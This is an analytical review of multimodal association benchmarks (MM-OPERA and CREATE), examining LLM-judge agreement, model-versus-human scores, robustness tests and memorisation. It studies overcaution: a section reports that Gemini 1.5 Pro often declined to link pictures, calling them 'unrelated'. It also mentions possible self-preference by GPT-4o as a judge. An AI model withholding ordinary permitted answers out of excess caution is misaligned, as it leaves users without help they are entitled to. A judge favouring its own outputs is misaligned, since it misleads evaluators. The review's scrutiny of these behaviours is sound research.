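The judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. To test the 0 to 4 scores, Huang and colleagues compared 300 of GPT-4o's scores with those of eight people. The scores matched exactly in 78.33 per cent of cases and differed by one point in the rest. The average difference was only 0.077 points because differences in opposite directions partly cancelled out. For the 65 one-point differences to produce that average across all 300 scores, about 44 must have gone one way and 21 the other, so either GPT-4o or the people were somewhat more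 generous.

Exact agreement can look better than it is, because two judges will often agree by chance if they both use one score most of the time. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a paper on how consistent model judges are, gives an extreme case: if two judges each give the same label 95 per cent of the time, they will agree on that label in about 90 per cent of cases by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

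κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Huang and colleagues don't report it for the 0 to 4 scores, although many of those scores are 2s. If GPT-4o and the people each gave 2 points to 60 per cent of the answers and each of the other four scores to 10 per cent, they would agree 40 per cent of the time by chance. An observed agreement of 78.33 per cent would then give a kappa of about 0.64, which is still substantial but less impressive than the raw figure.

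To check the path scores, eight people with relevant expertise rated 200 paths. Their average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 for reasonableness and 0.68 for distinctiveness. On knowledgeability, GPT-4o matched the majority of the people 83.5 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. The total path scores from people and GPT-4o differed by 0.196 on average, and 81 per cent of them differed by no more than 0.20. These checks show that GPT-4o rates steps much as people do, but they don't test the formula that combines the ratings, because Huang and colleagues used the same formula for both sets.

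### Length, order and self-preference

Model judges sometimes favour longer answers. Excluding 1-point answers, which tend to be short, Huang and colleagues found that answer length had a correlation of 0.376 with the 0 to 4 score and 0.291 with the path score. They call the bias "minimal" in the main text and the correlation "moderate" in the appendix. The first correlation means that length accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in scores, but not whether the judge rewards length itself or better answers need more words. Padding some answers without adding content and scoring them again would distinguish between these explanations.

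A later study suggests that GPT-4o does not strongly prefer longer answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges on pairs of chatbot answers and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice (0.003 for GPT-4o). Choosing between two answers is a different task from scoring one against a reference, so this is only indirect evidence about MM-OPERA.

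To test whether order affected the scores, Huang and colleagues shuffled the reference answer and the model's answer in the judge's prompt for 500 questions of each kind. The average score changed by 0.087 points on the 0 to 4 scale, which is small. The average path score changed by 0.156, which is harder to dismiss for in-context questions because the nine models' average path scores on them ranged only from about 0.2 to 0.6.

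A judge may also favour its own answers. Huang and colleagues had both judges score nine models, including GPT-4o, on 500 questions of each kind, and concluded that self-preference was minimal. GPT-4o's score rate was almost the same under both judges, at 67.8 per cent from each on remote-item questions. But DeepSeek-V3 gave the other eight models an average of about 3 points more than GPT-4o did on remote-item questions, and about 5 points more on in-context ones, so GPT-4o's lead was larger when it judged itself. This could be mild self-preference, or DeepSeek-V3 could be more lenient with weaker answers. GPT-4o came first under both judges, so only the size of its lead is in doubt.

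Newer models might judge better than GPT-4o. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively better, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with the correct label 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 96.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. MM-OPERA makes judging easier by giving GPT-4o a reference answer. The model relies most on its own knowledge when a good answer differs from the reference, as with cricket.

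## MM-OPERA: results, human comparison and robustness checks

Huang and colleagues tested sixteen models, the newest from spring 2025, and concluded that the models are "far below humans" at association. The results support this for in-context questions, which give an example pair and ask for the missing half of a second pair. But on remote-item questions, which only ask what links two pictures, the best model got full marks about as often as people did.

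### Scores of models and people

The table shows results, in per cent, for the strongest models, a few others discussed later, and people. HR-4 is the share of answers that got the full 4 points, and HR-3 is the share that got 3 or 4.

| Solver | Remote-item score rate | Remote-item HR-3 | Remote-item HR-4 | In-context score rate | In-context HR-3 | In-context HR-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
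| People | 61.88 | 48.97 | 22.84 | 68.69 | 61.47 | 31.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 60.05 | 41.75 | 23.89 | 63.09 | 41.15 | 12.85 |
| o4-mini | 60.33 | 37.89 | 19.86 | 61.55 | 36.60 | 10.24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 59.11 | 36.60 | 17.73 | 61.42 | 37.88 | 9.74 |
| GPT-4o | 59.72 | 28.83 | 10.89 | 58.26 | 29.62 | 6.27 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.86 | 22.91 | 7.88 | 51.05 | 14.51 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.34 | 20.97 | 8.95 | 42.16 | 11.05 | 2.45 |
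| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.28 | 20.36 | 5.35 | 53.50 | 16.62 | 1.08 |

On remote-item questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview was the only model that got full marks more often than people, and only slightly. Huang and colleagues omit it from the comparison in their conference slides, where they call o4-mini the best model on this measure and compare its 19.86 per cent with people's 22.84. People led Gemini by 7 percentage points when 3-point answers were also counted. On in-context questions, people led on every measure and got full marks about two and a half times as often.

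The three models with the most full marks on both tasks (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) all reason at length before answering. They are also newer than most of the others, so reasoning may not fully explain their results. GPT-4o's score rate on remote-item questions is almost the same as theirs, but it got full marks less than half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

All sixteen models got full marks more often on remote-item questions than on in-context ones, while people did the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Pro got full marks about twice as often as GPT-4o on both tasks, so its in-context rate is still only about half its remote-item rate.

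An example pair should help a solver who reasons about relations. A solver who sees only an armadillo and Kevlar can think of several links but can't tell which one the question-writer meant. Having to extend the relation to a third picture lets the solver discard the links that don't apply there. People may have used the example this way, and the models may have made less use of it.

Misreading the extra picture may explain some of the drop, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If the tasks were otherwise equally hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have to misread 46 per cent of the extra pictures to fall from 23.89 to 12.85 per cent.

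### Comparing the two tasks

Huang and colleagues write that most models do better on remote-item questions, by about 5 to 7 percentage points according to their appendix. This is true of full marks but not of the average score (the score rate). Nine of the sixteen models have a higher score rate on in-context questions, where the average for all sixteen is 50.3 per cent, compared with 48.9 per cent on remote-item questions.

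A model can get fewer full marks and still have a higher score rate if it also gets fewer very low marks. The main results don't list the 0s, 1s and 2s separately, but subtracting the points from the 3s and 4s gives the average of the remaining answers:

| Solver and task | 4 points | 3 points | 0 to 2 points | Average score of the 0 to 2 group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, remote-item | 23.9% | 17.9% | 58.3% | 1.56 |
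| Gemini 2.5 Pro, in-context | 12.9% | 28.3% | 58.9% | 1.97 |
| People, remote-item | 22.8% | 26.1% | 51.0% | 1.52 |
| People, in-context | 31.7% | 29.8% | 38.5% | 1.52 |

Nearly all of Gemini's weaker in-context answers must have scored exactly 2 points. At most 2 per cent of its in-context answers scored 0 or 1, compared with between 13 and 25 per cent of its remote-item answers. The judge's instructions may partly explain this. For in-context questions, they forbid giving 0 to an answer that misses the point unless it also gets a fact wrong. The instructions for remote-item questions contain no such rule.

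People scored 0 or 1 on at least 9 per cent of in-context questions, perhaps because they were more willing to admit that they didn't know. These low scores bring their score rate closer to Gemini's. People and Gemini differ by less than 6 points on the in-context score rate, but by almost 19 points on how often they got full marks.

Huang and colleagues also cite the path scores, which rate each step of an explanation, as evidence that in-context questions are harder. Nine models averaged more than 1.1 on 500 remote-item questions and less than 0.7 on 500 in-context ones. But the judge had an extra instruction for in-context answers, to give every step a low score if the answer was irrelevant or incorrect.

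The in-context paths may also be shorter. The judge writes a separate path for each pair, and a path such as peach basket → basketball hoop has only one step. If each path gets its own score, a one-step path can score at most 0.9, while a two-step path, the most common length in remote-item answers, can score up to 1.71.

The 500 remote-item questions were also unusually easy. With GPT-4o as judge, the nine models averaged a score rate of 57.0 per cent on them, against 48.8 per cent on the full set. A random sample of that size should come within about 2 points of the full average, as the in-context sample did (47.9 against 48.7 per cent). The path scores are therefore poor evidence about which task is harder, and the rates of full marks are better evidence.

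### The human baseline

The human scores come from 24 undergraduate and graduate students, who answered 485 remote-item and 436 in-context questions in total. Each student answered fewer than 40, so almost every question got only one human answer. The human HR-4 therefore has a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points on each task, or more if students differed a lot in ability. Gemini's one-point lead and o4-mini's three-point deficit on remote-item questions are both within this margin, but the in-context gap is far outside it.

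Huang and colleagues measure what they call a "creativity gap" by the share of answers that get exactly 3 points, which is a doubtful measure of creativity. On in-context questions, the share was 29.82 per cent for people and 28.30 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given the margin, these figures are too close to show a gap.

A more serious problem is that the students and the models were scored on different sets of questions. The students' questions relied on widely accessible knowledge, while the models' scores cover the whole benchmark, including Chinese puns and obscure history. Limiting the students' questions in this way is fair to them, since they can't be expected to know as many facts as a model, but it probably makes the models look worse. Huang and colleagues could correct for this without collecting new answers by reporting the models' scores on the students' 921 questions.

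The choice of questions could also explain some of the reversal between the tasks. If the students' in-context questions were easier than their remote-item questions, the students would do better on the in-context task even if the example pair didn't help.

People may also have an advantage because full marks depend on matching the logic of the reference answer. The question writers were mostly students, and students with a similar background may be more likely to think of the same link. But this should help at least as much on remote-item questions, where more links are possible, and people did not get full marks more often than Gemini there, so it probably explains little of the in-context gap. Even with these reservations, models from early 2025 were probably worse than students at applying a relation from one pair to another, though by an uncertain amount.

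### Different pictures of the same concepts

Many remote-item questions show the same two concepts in different photographs. A model that connects the concepts should score about the same each time. Huang and colleagues grouped these questions and measured the difference between the highest and lowest score in each group. On the scale from 0 to 4, the average difference was 0.44 points for GPT-4o, 0.68 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.00 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.22 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.34 for VILA1.5, an open model.

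MM-OPERA concludes that most models associate "at a surface feature level". The test can't support a conclusion that strong, because a model that fails to recognise Kevlar in one photograph will lose points on that question even if it connects concepts well whenever it recognises them.

Some of the variation may also come from randomness in the models' answers. The models ran at their default settings, which usually allow a model to answer the same question differently on a second try. Huang and colleagues don't report how much scores vary when the pictures stay the same, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.44 or the 1.34 comes from the pictures.

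Steady scores aren't necessarily a good sign either, because a model that gave a bland 2-point answer to every question would have a difference of zero.

### Words in place of pictures

Huang and colleagues retested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash on 400 remote-item questions, replacing one or both pictures with text descriptions. They report that scores stayed the same or rose for over 87 per cent of the questions across all three models. They also report that GPT-4o's score fell on 49.8 per cent of the questions, and by 2 points or more on 16.8 per cent.

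The two results must come from different conditions, which is why they seem to contradict each other. GPT-4o's large drop occurred when text replaced only one of the pictures. In that condition, its score held or rose on at most 50.2 per cent of the questions, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's on at most 77.3 per cent, so the figure of over 87 per cent can't apply there. That figure fits the condition in which text replaced both pictures, where GPT-4o's score fell on only about 8 per cent of the questions.

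When text descriptions replaced the pictures, scores rose by at least 1 point on 33 to 46 per cent of the questions and by at least 2 points on 11 to 15 per cent. Random variation would produce about as many falls as rises, so the descriptions evidently helped. These models lost many points because they misread the pictures or missed what mattered in them.

How much of this is due to visual perception depends on how the descriptions are worded. In one question, a picture of a person looking through a magnifying glass stands for the word "see", and the reference answer describes the picture as "See". A model given that description would already have half the pun, because the text identifies the relevant idea as well as making the picture clear.

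GPT-4o's trouble with one picture and one description is harder to explain. Huang and colleagues suggest that it relies on visual details that text can't convey. If so, replacing both pictures with descriptions should have hurt its performance more than replacing one, but it hurt far less. Their other suggestion, that GPT-4o has difficulty combining information from pictures and text, fits the results better. The question may also simply have confused it. The standard prompt asks about "two images", and a model given one image and a piece of text might take the text for a caption.

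### Reversed order

The connection between two images, such as an armadillo and Kevlar, does not depend on their order. When Huang and colleagues swapped the order of the images in 400 remote-item questions, GPT-4o's score stayed the same in 69.25 per cent of cases, Gemini 1.5 Flash's in 58.75 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro's in 40.25 per cent.

Some of these changes would probably have occurred without the reversal, for the same reason as with the different photographs. But Gemini 1.5 Pro did noticeably better with the original order, and random variation would not favour one order. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model treats the first picture as context and the second as the target. That might help with questions whose reference path runs from the first picture to the second, such as the one about the centaur and the calendar.

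### Why answers scored badly

To find out what went wrong, Huang and colleagues examined 50 answers with 2 points or fewer on each task from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They found four main problems, and many answers had more than one:

| Problem | Share of answers | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | 53% | Gave a link so broad that it says little |
| Knowledge retrieval gap | 48% | Did not bring up a relevant fact |
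| Perceptual misalignment | 45% | Missed or misread something in a picture |
| Limited insight and excessive caution | 23% | Described the items but would not connect them |

The question about the Oreo face and the QR-code castle shows how one problem leads to another. Its reference answer, "hidden symbols", depends on two chains:

- Oreo → human face → hidden symbols
- castle → QR code → hidden symbols

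GPT-4o described the pictures as a portrait made of Oreos and a "fantasy castle landscape". It missed the QR code, so it could not begin the second chain. The two pictures were still both works of imagination, and GPT-4o answered "creativity".

Huang and colleagues count this answer under both perception and overgeneralisation, but the vague link seems to result from the missed code. Asking GPT-4o again after telling it about the code would show whether it could find the link. Even then it might not say "hidden symbols", since the Oreo face isn't really hidden. "Pictures built out of other things" would arguably be a better answer.

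Overgeneralisation may be the most common problem partly because of how the scoring works. The rubric gives 2 points to answers that are "overly broad", and the analysis covers only answers with 2 points or fewer, so it was bound to find many broad ones. A model is also likely to offer a broad link when it has missed something in a picture or can't recall a fact. The 53 per cent figure therefore seems to describe the bad answers rather than explain what caused them.

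The categories can also be hard to tell apart. In the question about the peach basket, the basketball hoop and the phonograph, the reference answer is a modern speaker, because each pair shows how a piece of equipment evolved. Gemini 1.5 Pro identified "peaches in a basket", named the relation "container and its contents", and proposed vinyl records in a case. The case study labels this answer as overgeneralisation and a perception problem. In their slides, Huang and colleagues attribute it to a failure to retrieve knowledge, which led to superficial pattern matching.

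However the error is labelled, this answer is one of the clearer published examples of a failure to carry a relation over. A basket and a hoop are both containers of a sort, so neither is the contents of the other. Records do go with a phonograph, but not in the way the example pair go together. Gemini seems to have chosen something that commonly goes with the third picture and then written an explanation to fit, as a child might match the dog to the doghouse without looking at the bird and the nest.

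The published successes are open to the same doubt. In one, the example pair is simple sums followed by an integral, and the third picture is a musical note. GPT-4o proposed a complex sheet of music, named the relation "complexity progression", and got 4 points. The explanation is good, but a musical note suggests sheet music even without the example pair. Changing the pair while keeping the note would test whether the model relied on the note alone.

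Scores also vary with the type of link. On remote-item questions, models did worst on shared traits, the group that includes the Oreo question, with score rates of about 36 to 56 per cent. They did best on metaphors, with 52 to 65 per cent for the top models. Shared traits require the least relational reasoning, but any two things share many traits, and the model has to name the one that the question-writer had in mind.

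### Caution and Gemini 1.5 Pro

Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rate on remote-item questions was 10.5 points below that of the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to Pro's more cautious answers. In a sample of 500 questions, Pro got 1 point on nearly 20 per cent, often for calling the pictures "unrelated", while Flash got 1 point on fewer than 10 per cent. When Pro gave no link, Flash tended to give a superficial one, which earns 2 points.

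Caution could account for much of the gap between Pro and Flash in that sample. Pro trailed by 3.6 percentage points on those 500 questions, and a model's score rate falls by 2.5 percentage points if 10 per cent of its answers get 1 point instead of 2. On the full benchmark, the published figures imply that at least 24 per cent of Pro's answers scored 0 or 1, compared with at most 7 per cent of Flash's, but they don't show whether Pro was refusing to guess or getting facts wrong.

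Pro was at least as good as Flash at finding the intended link. It got full marks on 8.95 per cent of remote-item questions, compared with 7.88 per cent for Flash, and was also slightly ahead on in-context questions. Its low score rate mostly reflects how it responded when it had no good answer.

Huang and colleagues go further and argue that checks on factual accuracy and ethics can limit creative association. They did not test this. One way would have been to tell Pro to give its best guess. Their failure analysis gives little support to the claim about ethics, because models declined for safety or ethical reasons in only about 1 per cent of the low-scoring answers.

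### Recall and exposure in training

A model doesn't have to work out a connection it already knows, and the results for different languages suggest that this matters more on remote-item questions than on in-context ones. Huang and colleagues compared fourteen models on the English questions and on those that draw on other languages. On remote-item questions, all fourteen had a higher score rate on the non-English group, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 68.9 per cent against 59.0 per cent for English. On in-context questions, all fourteen did worse on the non-English group, with Gemini at 57.9 per cent against 64.5 per cent.

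Huang and colleagues suggest that a remote-item question about a proverb often depends mainly on retrieving one specific fact, which models with broad knowledge do well. In-context questions also require the model to transfer a relation, which the researchers think models do better in English because most training text is English. The first suggestion fits the rest of the results, since a model that knows the fact would get full marks more often on remote-item questions than on in-context ones. The second is harder to assess because the two groups of questions differ in content as well as language.

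Models may also have been trained on some of the puzzles themselves. A third of MM-OPERA, roughly 3,800 questions, comes from the public Remote Associates Test. The classic test has only thirty items, so the benchmark must reuse items with different pictures or draw on later versions. If most of the 3,800 are remote-item questions, which would suit the form of the test, they make up nearly half of that task. A model that had memorized "club" as the answer to "sandwich", "golf" and "house" would find it easier to answer a question with pictures of golf and a sandwich.

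Research on text puzzles shows that such exposure is common. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models the first 40 per cent of the words of well-known riddles and asked for the rest. The models that reproduced more riddles nearly word for word also solved more of them (rank correlation 0.88). This suggests that the models recalled answers, though stronger models may be better at both remembering and reasoning. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that six models showed signs of having memorised, on average, 72.5 per cent of a sample of questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions.

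A model can do poorly on a test even if the items were in its training data. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did "surprisingly poorly" on a text version of the Remote Associates Test, whose items had been in print for decades. Newer models may have memorized more of them.

Comparing scores on the borrowed and newly written questions would show how much exposure matters, but Huang and colleagues don't report this comparison. If the models did much better on the borrowed questions, some of their success on remote-item questions would be due to memory, and the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and people would be less similar than they look.

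No MM-OPERA scores appear to have been published for models released in 2026. The results on Huang and colleagues' project page include no models newer than those in their paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved so much on GPT-4o that its gap with people is weak evidence of how current models would compare. New tests would also be harder to interpret, because the benchmark's questions and reference answers are now public and later models may have trained on them.

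## CREATE: finding the word that links three pictures

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues released CREATE, a picture version of the Remote Associates Test with 155 puzzles. Each puzzle shows three photographs, and the model must name the concept that links them. The answer is a word or short phrase, so there is no explanation to score. They tested eleven vision-language models, including several new at the time. The models also attempted a text version of every puzzle, whereas MM-OPERA replaced pictures with text for only 400 of its questions.

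### From a screwdriver to a cocktail

One puzzle shows a grasshopper, a sidecar and a screwdriver, and the answer is "cocktail". A solver can get there in three steps:

1. Find the right word for each picture. "Insect", "motorcycle" and "tool" are accurate but lead nowhere.
2. Find a second meaning for each word. A screwdriver is also a drink of vodka and orange juice, and a grasshopper and a sidecar are drinks too.
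3. Find the category that the second meanings share.

The steps can come in a different order. Someone who sees the screwdriver and thinks of the drink can guess "cocktail" and then check whether a cocktail shares the insect's name.

A model can't solve the puzzle by looking for what the photographs have in common, because an insect, a sidecar and a tool have nothing to do with drinks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Things that are green", and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "things with handles". Surface matching on familiar word groups is still possible, because "grasshopper", "sidecar" and "screwdriver" appear together in lists of cocktails.

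Unlike in the classic test, all three cues have the same relation to the answer. The grasshopper, sidecar and screwdriver are all cocktails, and in another puzzle a bed, a bank and a mouth are all parts of a river. These relations are simple, so the hard part is getting from one meaning of each word to its second meaning.

### Making the puzzles

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, wrote the puzzles as text. Yang and colleagues gave it 532 subject areas, such as food and space, and asked it for answer words, each with a group of cue words. Every cue word needed one meaning that linked it to the answer and another, more common meaning that a photograph could show. A typical viewer also had to name the photograph with that exact word. A picture of a crane works, but a close-up of an eye fails as a cue for "iris" because people would say "eye".

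Gemini proposed 3,340 cue words, which Yang and colleagues filtered in three ways. They used word frequencies in film subtitles and Wikipedia to estimate how familiar each word was, and a model trained on human ratings to estimate how easily the word calls up a mental image. They also compared embeddings to check that the pictured meaning was far from the answer. This left 729 text puzzles. The researchers then searched two free stock-photo sites for suitable pictures, and 155 puzzles made it into the benchmark.

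Yang and colleagues chose and checked the photographs themselves. A stricter method would have been to have people name the pictures first, as Wu, Chen and Chen (2022) did in *Measuring Conceptual Associations* for a Chinese picture version of the test. About 100 people named each picture, and the researchers kept only pictures to which at least 75 per cent gave the same name. Yang and colleagues did ask the people who later attempted the puzzles whether they had thought of the intended words. Five people judged each of the 240 pictures, and they said yes in 875 of the 1,200 judgements (73 per cent). They answered after seeing the words, so hindsight may have raised the figure.

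### The shortcut in older picture riddles

Yang and colleagues chose not to reuse an existing set of 3,333 riddles, which Aditya, Yang and colleagues had collected from puzzle websites for *Combining Knowledge and Reasoning through Probabilistic Soft Logic for Image Puzzle Solving*. Each riddle has four pictures, and the solver has to find the word that connects them. In one riddle, the pictures show an autumn scene, a waterfall, rain and a falling statue, and the answer is "fall".

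That riddle needs several pictures, but many of the others don't. Yang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, caption a single picture from each riddle. The caption gave the exact answer to 42.9 per cent of the riddles, or 63.0 per cent counting synonyms. Aditya and colleagues had found that people solved 457 riddles almost perfectly, and suspected that most of these showed similar objects and did not need a conceptual link. A good score on the old riddles is therefore weak evidence that a model can make associations.

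In the same check on CREATE, the model's labels included the answer to only one of the 155 puzzles, and only when the model could offer five labels for the picture. The cues in that puzzle were "buck", "nickel" and "bills", and one of the model's labels for the nickel was the answer, "money".

### Scores of people and models

Yang and colleagues recruited 25 people through university mailing lists. Each person attempted 16 puzzles from a set of 80, so five people saw each puzzle. Participants had three guesses per puzzle and solved 16.5 per cent on the first guess and 22.8 per cent by the third.

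The models attempted the same 80 puzzles with four different prompts. The plain prompt simply asks for the shared concept, and the two-shot prompt includes two solved examples. The detailed prompt explains that the solver has to look for a second meaning of each word. The stepwise prompt tells the model to name the pictures before looking for the link. The table gives a selection of the scores, in per cent:

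| Solver | Plain | Two-shot | Detailed | Stepwise | Text-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (three guesses) | 22.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.5 | 45.0 | 52.5 | 43.8 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.5 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 73.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0 | 26.3 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.0 | 15.0 | 13.8 | 5.0 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 56.3 |
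| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.3 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 31.3 |

With the plain prompt, Opus 5.5 was the only model that beat the average person, and no other model solved more than 12.5 per cent of the puzzles. Because the test had only 80 puzzles and 25 people, the scores for Opus and for people could each be off by 8 to 10 percentage points. Opus's lead is larger if people also get only one guess, because their score is then 16.5 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent for Opus.

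The average human score on this test is low. Four of the 25 people solved nothing, five people gave about half of the correct answers, and the best person solved 12 of their 16 puzzles. For 56 of the 80 puzzles, at least one person found the answer, and Opus solved 22 of those. It also solved 4 of the 24 that no person solved. In one of these, the cues were "hook", "cross" and "jab", and Opus correctly answered "Boxing punches", while people suggested sewing, fishing and law.

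Better prompts change the ranking. The detailed prompt raised Opus's score to 52.5 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reached 28.8 per cent with the stepwise prompt. Haiku reached 26.3 per cent with two examples. All three scores are above the human average.

It isn't clear which prompt gives the fairest comparison between models and people. People saw the answer and the intended words after each puzzle, so they soon had solved examples to learn from, much like models given the two-shot prompt. But the examples don't seem to have helped people, who solved 22.5 per cent of their first eight puzzles and 23.0 per cent of their last eight.

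Opus scored 20 points higher with the detailed prompt, which suggests that some of its failures came mainly from a lack of instructions rather than from trouble recognising the pictures or making associations. A model that hasn't been told to look for second meanings may reasonably answer that the things in the photographs are green. The weaker models benefited less from the extra guidance, and some did worse. Gemma's average over five runs on the full set of 155 puzzles fell from 9.5 per cent with the plain prompt to 2.6 per cent with the detailed one, a drop too large and consistent to be chance.

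### Words in place of pictures

Every model scored at least 30 points higher when given the three cue words than when given the photographs with a plain prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most, at 66.3 points. Opus solved 90 per cent of the 80 puzzles that people attempted and 81.9 per cent of the full set. Scores were lower on the full set because those 80 puzzles were easier than the rest.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models can make the association but have trouble getting from a photograph to the intended concept, which they call "visual abstraction". The result clearly shows that the pictures make the puzzles much harder for models, but the reason is less certain because the cue words help in several ways at once. A model that reads "screwdriver" doesn't have to recognise the object or choose between "screwdriver" and "tool". It also has no photograph to suggest that the word means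 the tool and not the drink.

Choosing the right word is a large part of the difficulty. Yang and colleagues asked the models to name what each photograph showed, and the first answer was the intended word 21 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Even at 41 per cent per picture, a model would find all three words in only about 7 per cent of the puzzles if its successes were independent. Opus scored lowest, partly because the scoring rejected longer labels such as "bamboo steamer" for "steamer".

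But a wrong name doesn't always mean that the model misread the picture. In another test, the models named one picture after seeing the other two with their intended words. Opus gave the intended word for the third picture 88.3 per cent of the time, and Sol 75.4 per cent, up from 26.3 per cent. Some of Opus's gain may come from giving shorter answers, but Sol's gain is also large.

In one puzzle, Opus correctly labeled a picture "wedge" when the known word for another picture was "mule", but labeled it "brie" when the known word was "pump". Wedges, mules and pumps are all shoes. Opus presumably recognized cheese both times, and the known word affected the label. Finding the word and finding the category therefore seem to depend on each other, so it is hard to say that a model fails at the visual part and succeeds at the associative part.

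### When a model finds the words itself

The stepwise prompt gives more direct evidence, because it makes models write down a word for each picture. Models named all three intended words in 146 runs, but found the link in only 26 per cent of those runs, compared with 53 per cent when they received the same words as text. Yang and colleagues infer that the pictures interfere with linking the words.

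In these runs, the models had recovered all three words but were still only half as successful as with text. This fits poorly with the idea that their main problem is recovering the words.

One possible explanation is that models recall less about things they see than about things they read. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on factual questions about things in pictures, such as who invented them, counting only cases where the model had identified the thing correctly. Eleven models were less accurate with the picture than they or their underlying language models were with the name. For LLaVA-MORE-8B, accuracy fell from 41 to 23 per cent. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) also found that replacing a name with a picture halved factual recall.

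Venhoff and colleagues trace the problem to timing. A language model processes its input in a series of layers and retrieves facts about a named thing in the early ones. The worst-affected vision-language models identified what a picture showed only in later layers, after this retrieval normally happens.

This probably explains little of the gap between 26 and 53 per cent. The effect was small or absent in several models trained on pictures and text together from the start, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 3. It also shrank when models reasoned in writing. Pixtral Large scored 56 per cent from pictures without written reasoning and 71 per cent with it, almost the same as the 72 per cent it scored from text. The stepwise prompt already makes a model write the words down, so it should have much the same benefit. Even perfect recall about the tool in the photograph would not lead a model to a drink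 that happens to share its name.

A simpler explanation is that the photograph limits the word to one meaning. When a model has just described a picture of a screwdriver, "screwdriver" refers to the tool, whereas in a list the word could also mean the drink. Researchers could test this by giving a model its own three words in a new conversation without the pictures. If its score rose to 53 per cent, the pictures or the model's earlier description of them would be responsible for the lower score. Showing the photographs with the correct words printed beside them would then separate these two causes.

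### Literal answers and giving up

The wrong answers also suggest that models have trouble looking beyond what the pictures show. Yang and colleagues found that 22.8 per cent of the models' wrong answers described what the photographs literally showed, compared with 8.9 per cent of people's. One puzzle shows a Danish flag, a French horn and a bear claw. The answer is "pastry", but a model answered "Denmark", which fits only the flag. Another shows a spiral seashell, a bent elbow and a wagon wheel, which all share their names with types of pasta, but a model answered "spiral".

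"Spiral" is a surface match, but fewer than a quarter of the models' wrong answers were literal in this way.

People could also avoid giving a literal answer by giving up. They gave up on 37.5 per cent of the puzzles, nearly half of those they failed, and made no guess at all on 19.8 per cent. The models answered every puzzle. A person whose only idea was "things that are green" could recognise that it was a poor answer and say nothing, so some of people's literal ideas were never counted. The comparison therefore mixes the tendency to think literally with the ability to recognise a bad answer, which is a useful skill in itself.

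### What the comparison with people leaves out

People saw only the pictures, so nobody knows how much the cue words would have helped them. Many people who can't solve the cocktail puzzle from photographs would probably solve it from the words "grasshopper, sidecar, screwdriver". If the words helped people as much as they helped the models, the gap between pictures and words would come from the puzzles rather than from a weakness specific to vision-language models.

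Earlier studies with people give mixed results on whether picture puzzles are harder than word puzzles. In *A Visual Remote Associates Test and Its Validation* (Olteţeanu and Zunjani, 2020), 170 participants averaged 15.6 correct answers on 48 picture puzzles and 20.7 on 48 word puzzles. In *Visual and Linguistic Stimuli in the Remote Associates Test* (Toivainen, Olteteanu and colleagues, 2019), Russian speakers did about equally well on both (53 per cent for pictures and 55 for words), while Finnish speakers did better on pictures (63 per cent against 46).

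In both studies the picture and word puzzles had different answers, so the gaps partly reflect how hard each set was. The picture puzzles also let the solver stay with the pictured meaning, whereas in CREATE that meaning is the wrong one. In one puzzle, for example, a glove, a door handle and a pen lead to "hand", because hands go with all three. These studies suggest that pictures alone don't make association much harder for people, but they don't show what happens when a picture suggests the wrong meaning.

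The text-only scores may also overstate the models' ability, because a language model, Gemini, wrote the puzzles using categories and members it could readily produce. Yang and colleagues tested no Gemini models, but the eleven models they did test have learned from similar text, so they may find the same groupings easier than people would. For example, "driver", "shell" and "pipe" lead to "operating system", which is obvious to a programmer and to most language models but not to many other people.

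CREATE also tests knowledge of English. Toivainen and colleagues had to write new word puzzles because the English ones did not work when translated into Russian and Finnish, but they could use the same pictures in both countries. CREATE's pictures lack this advantage, since a photograph of a screwdriver can be linked to a cocktail only through the English word. A solver may score low because it doesn't know a word's second meaning or because it knows the meaning but fails to use it, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which.

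Even Opus's score of 90 per cent when given words is weak evidence of relational inference, because a model could have learned the categories from lists of cocktails or types of pasta.

### The text-only benchmark with the same name

In March 2026, Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues released an unrelated benchmark also called CREATE. It has no pictures, and each of its 931 questions asks for as many good connections as possible instead of one answer. For example, a model might have to connect the actor Dakota Johnson to people who have starred in fantasy or science-fiction films. The model answers with a list of paths, each made of factual links such as "stepdaughter of" or "appeared in".

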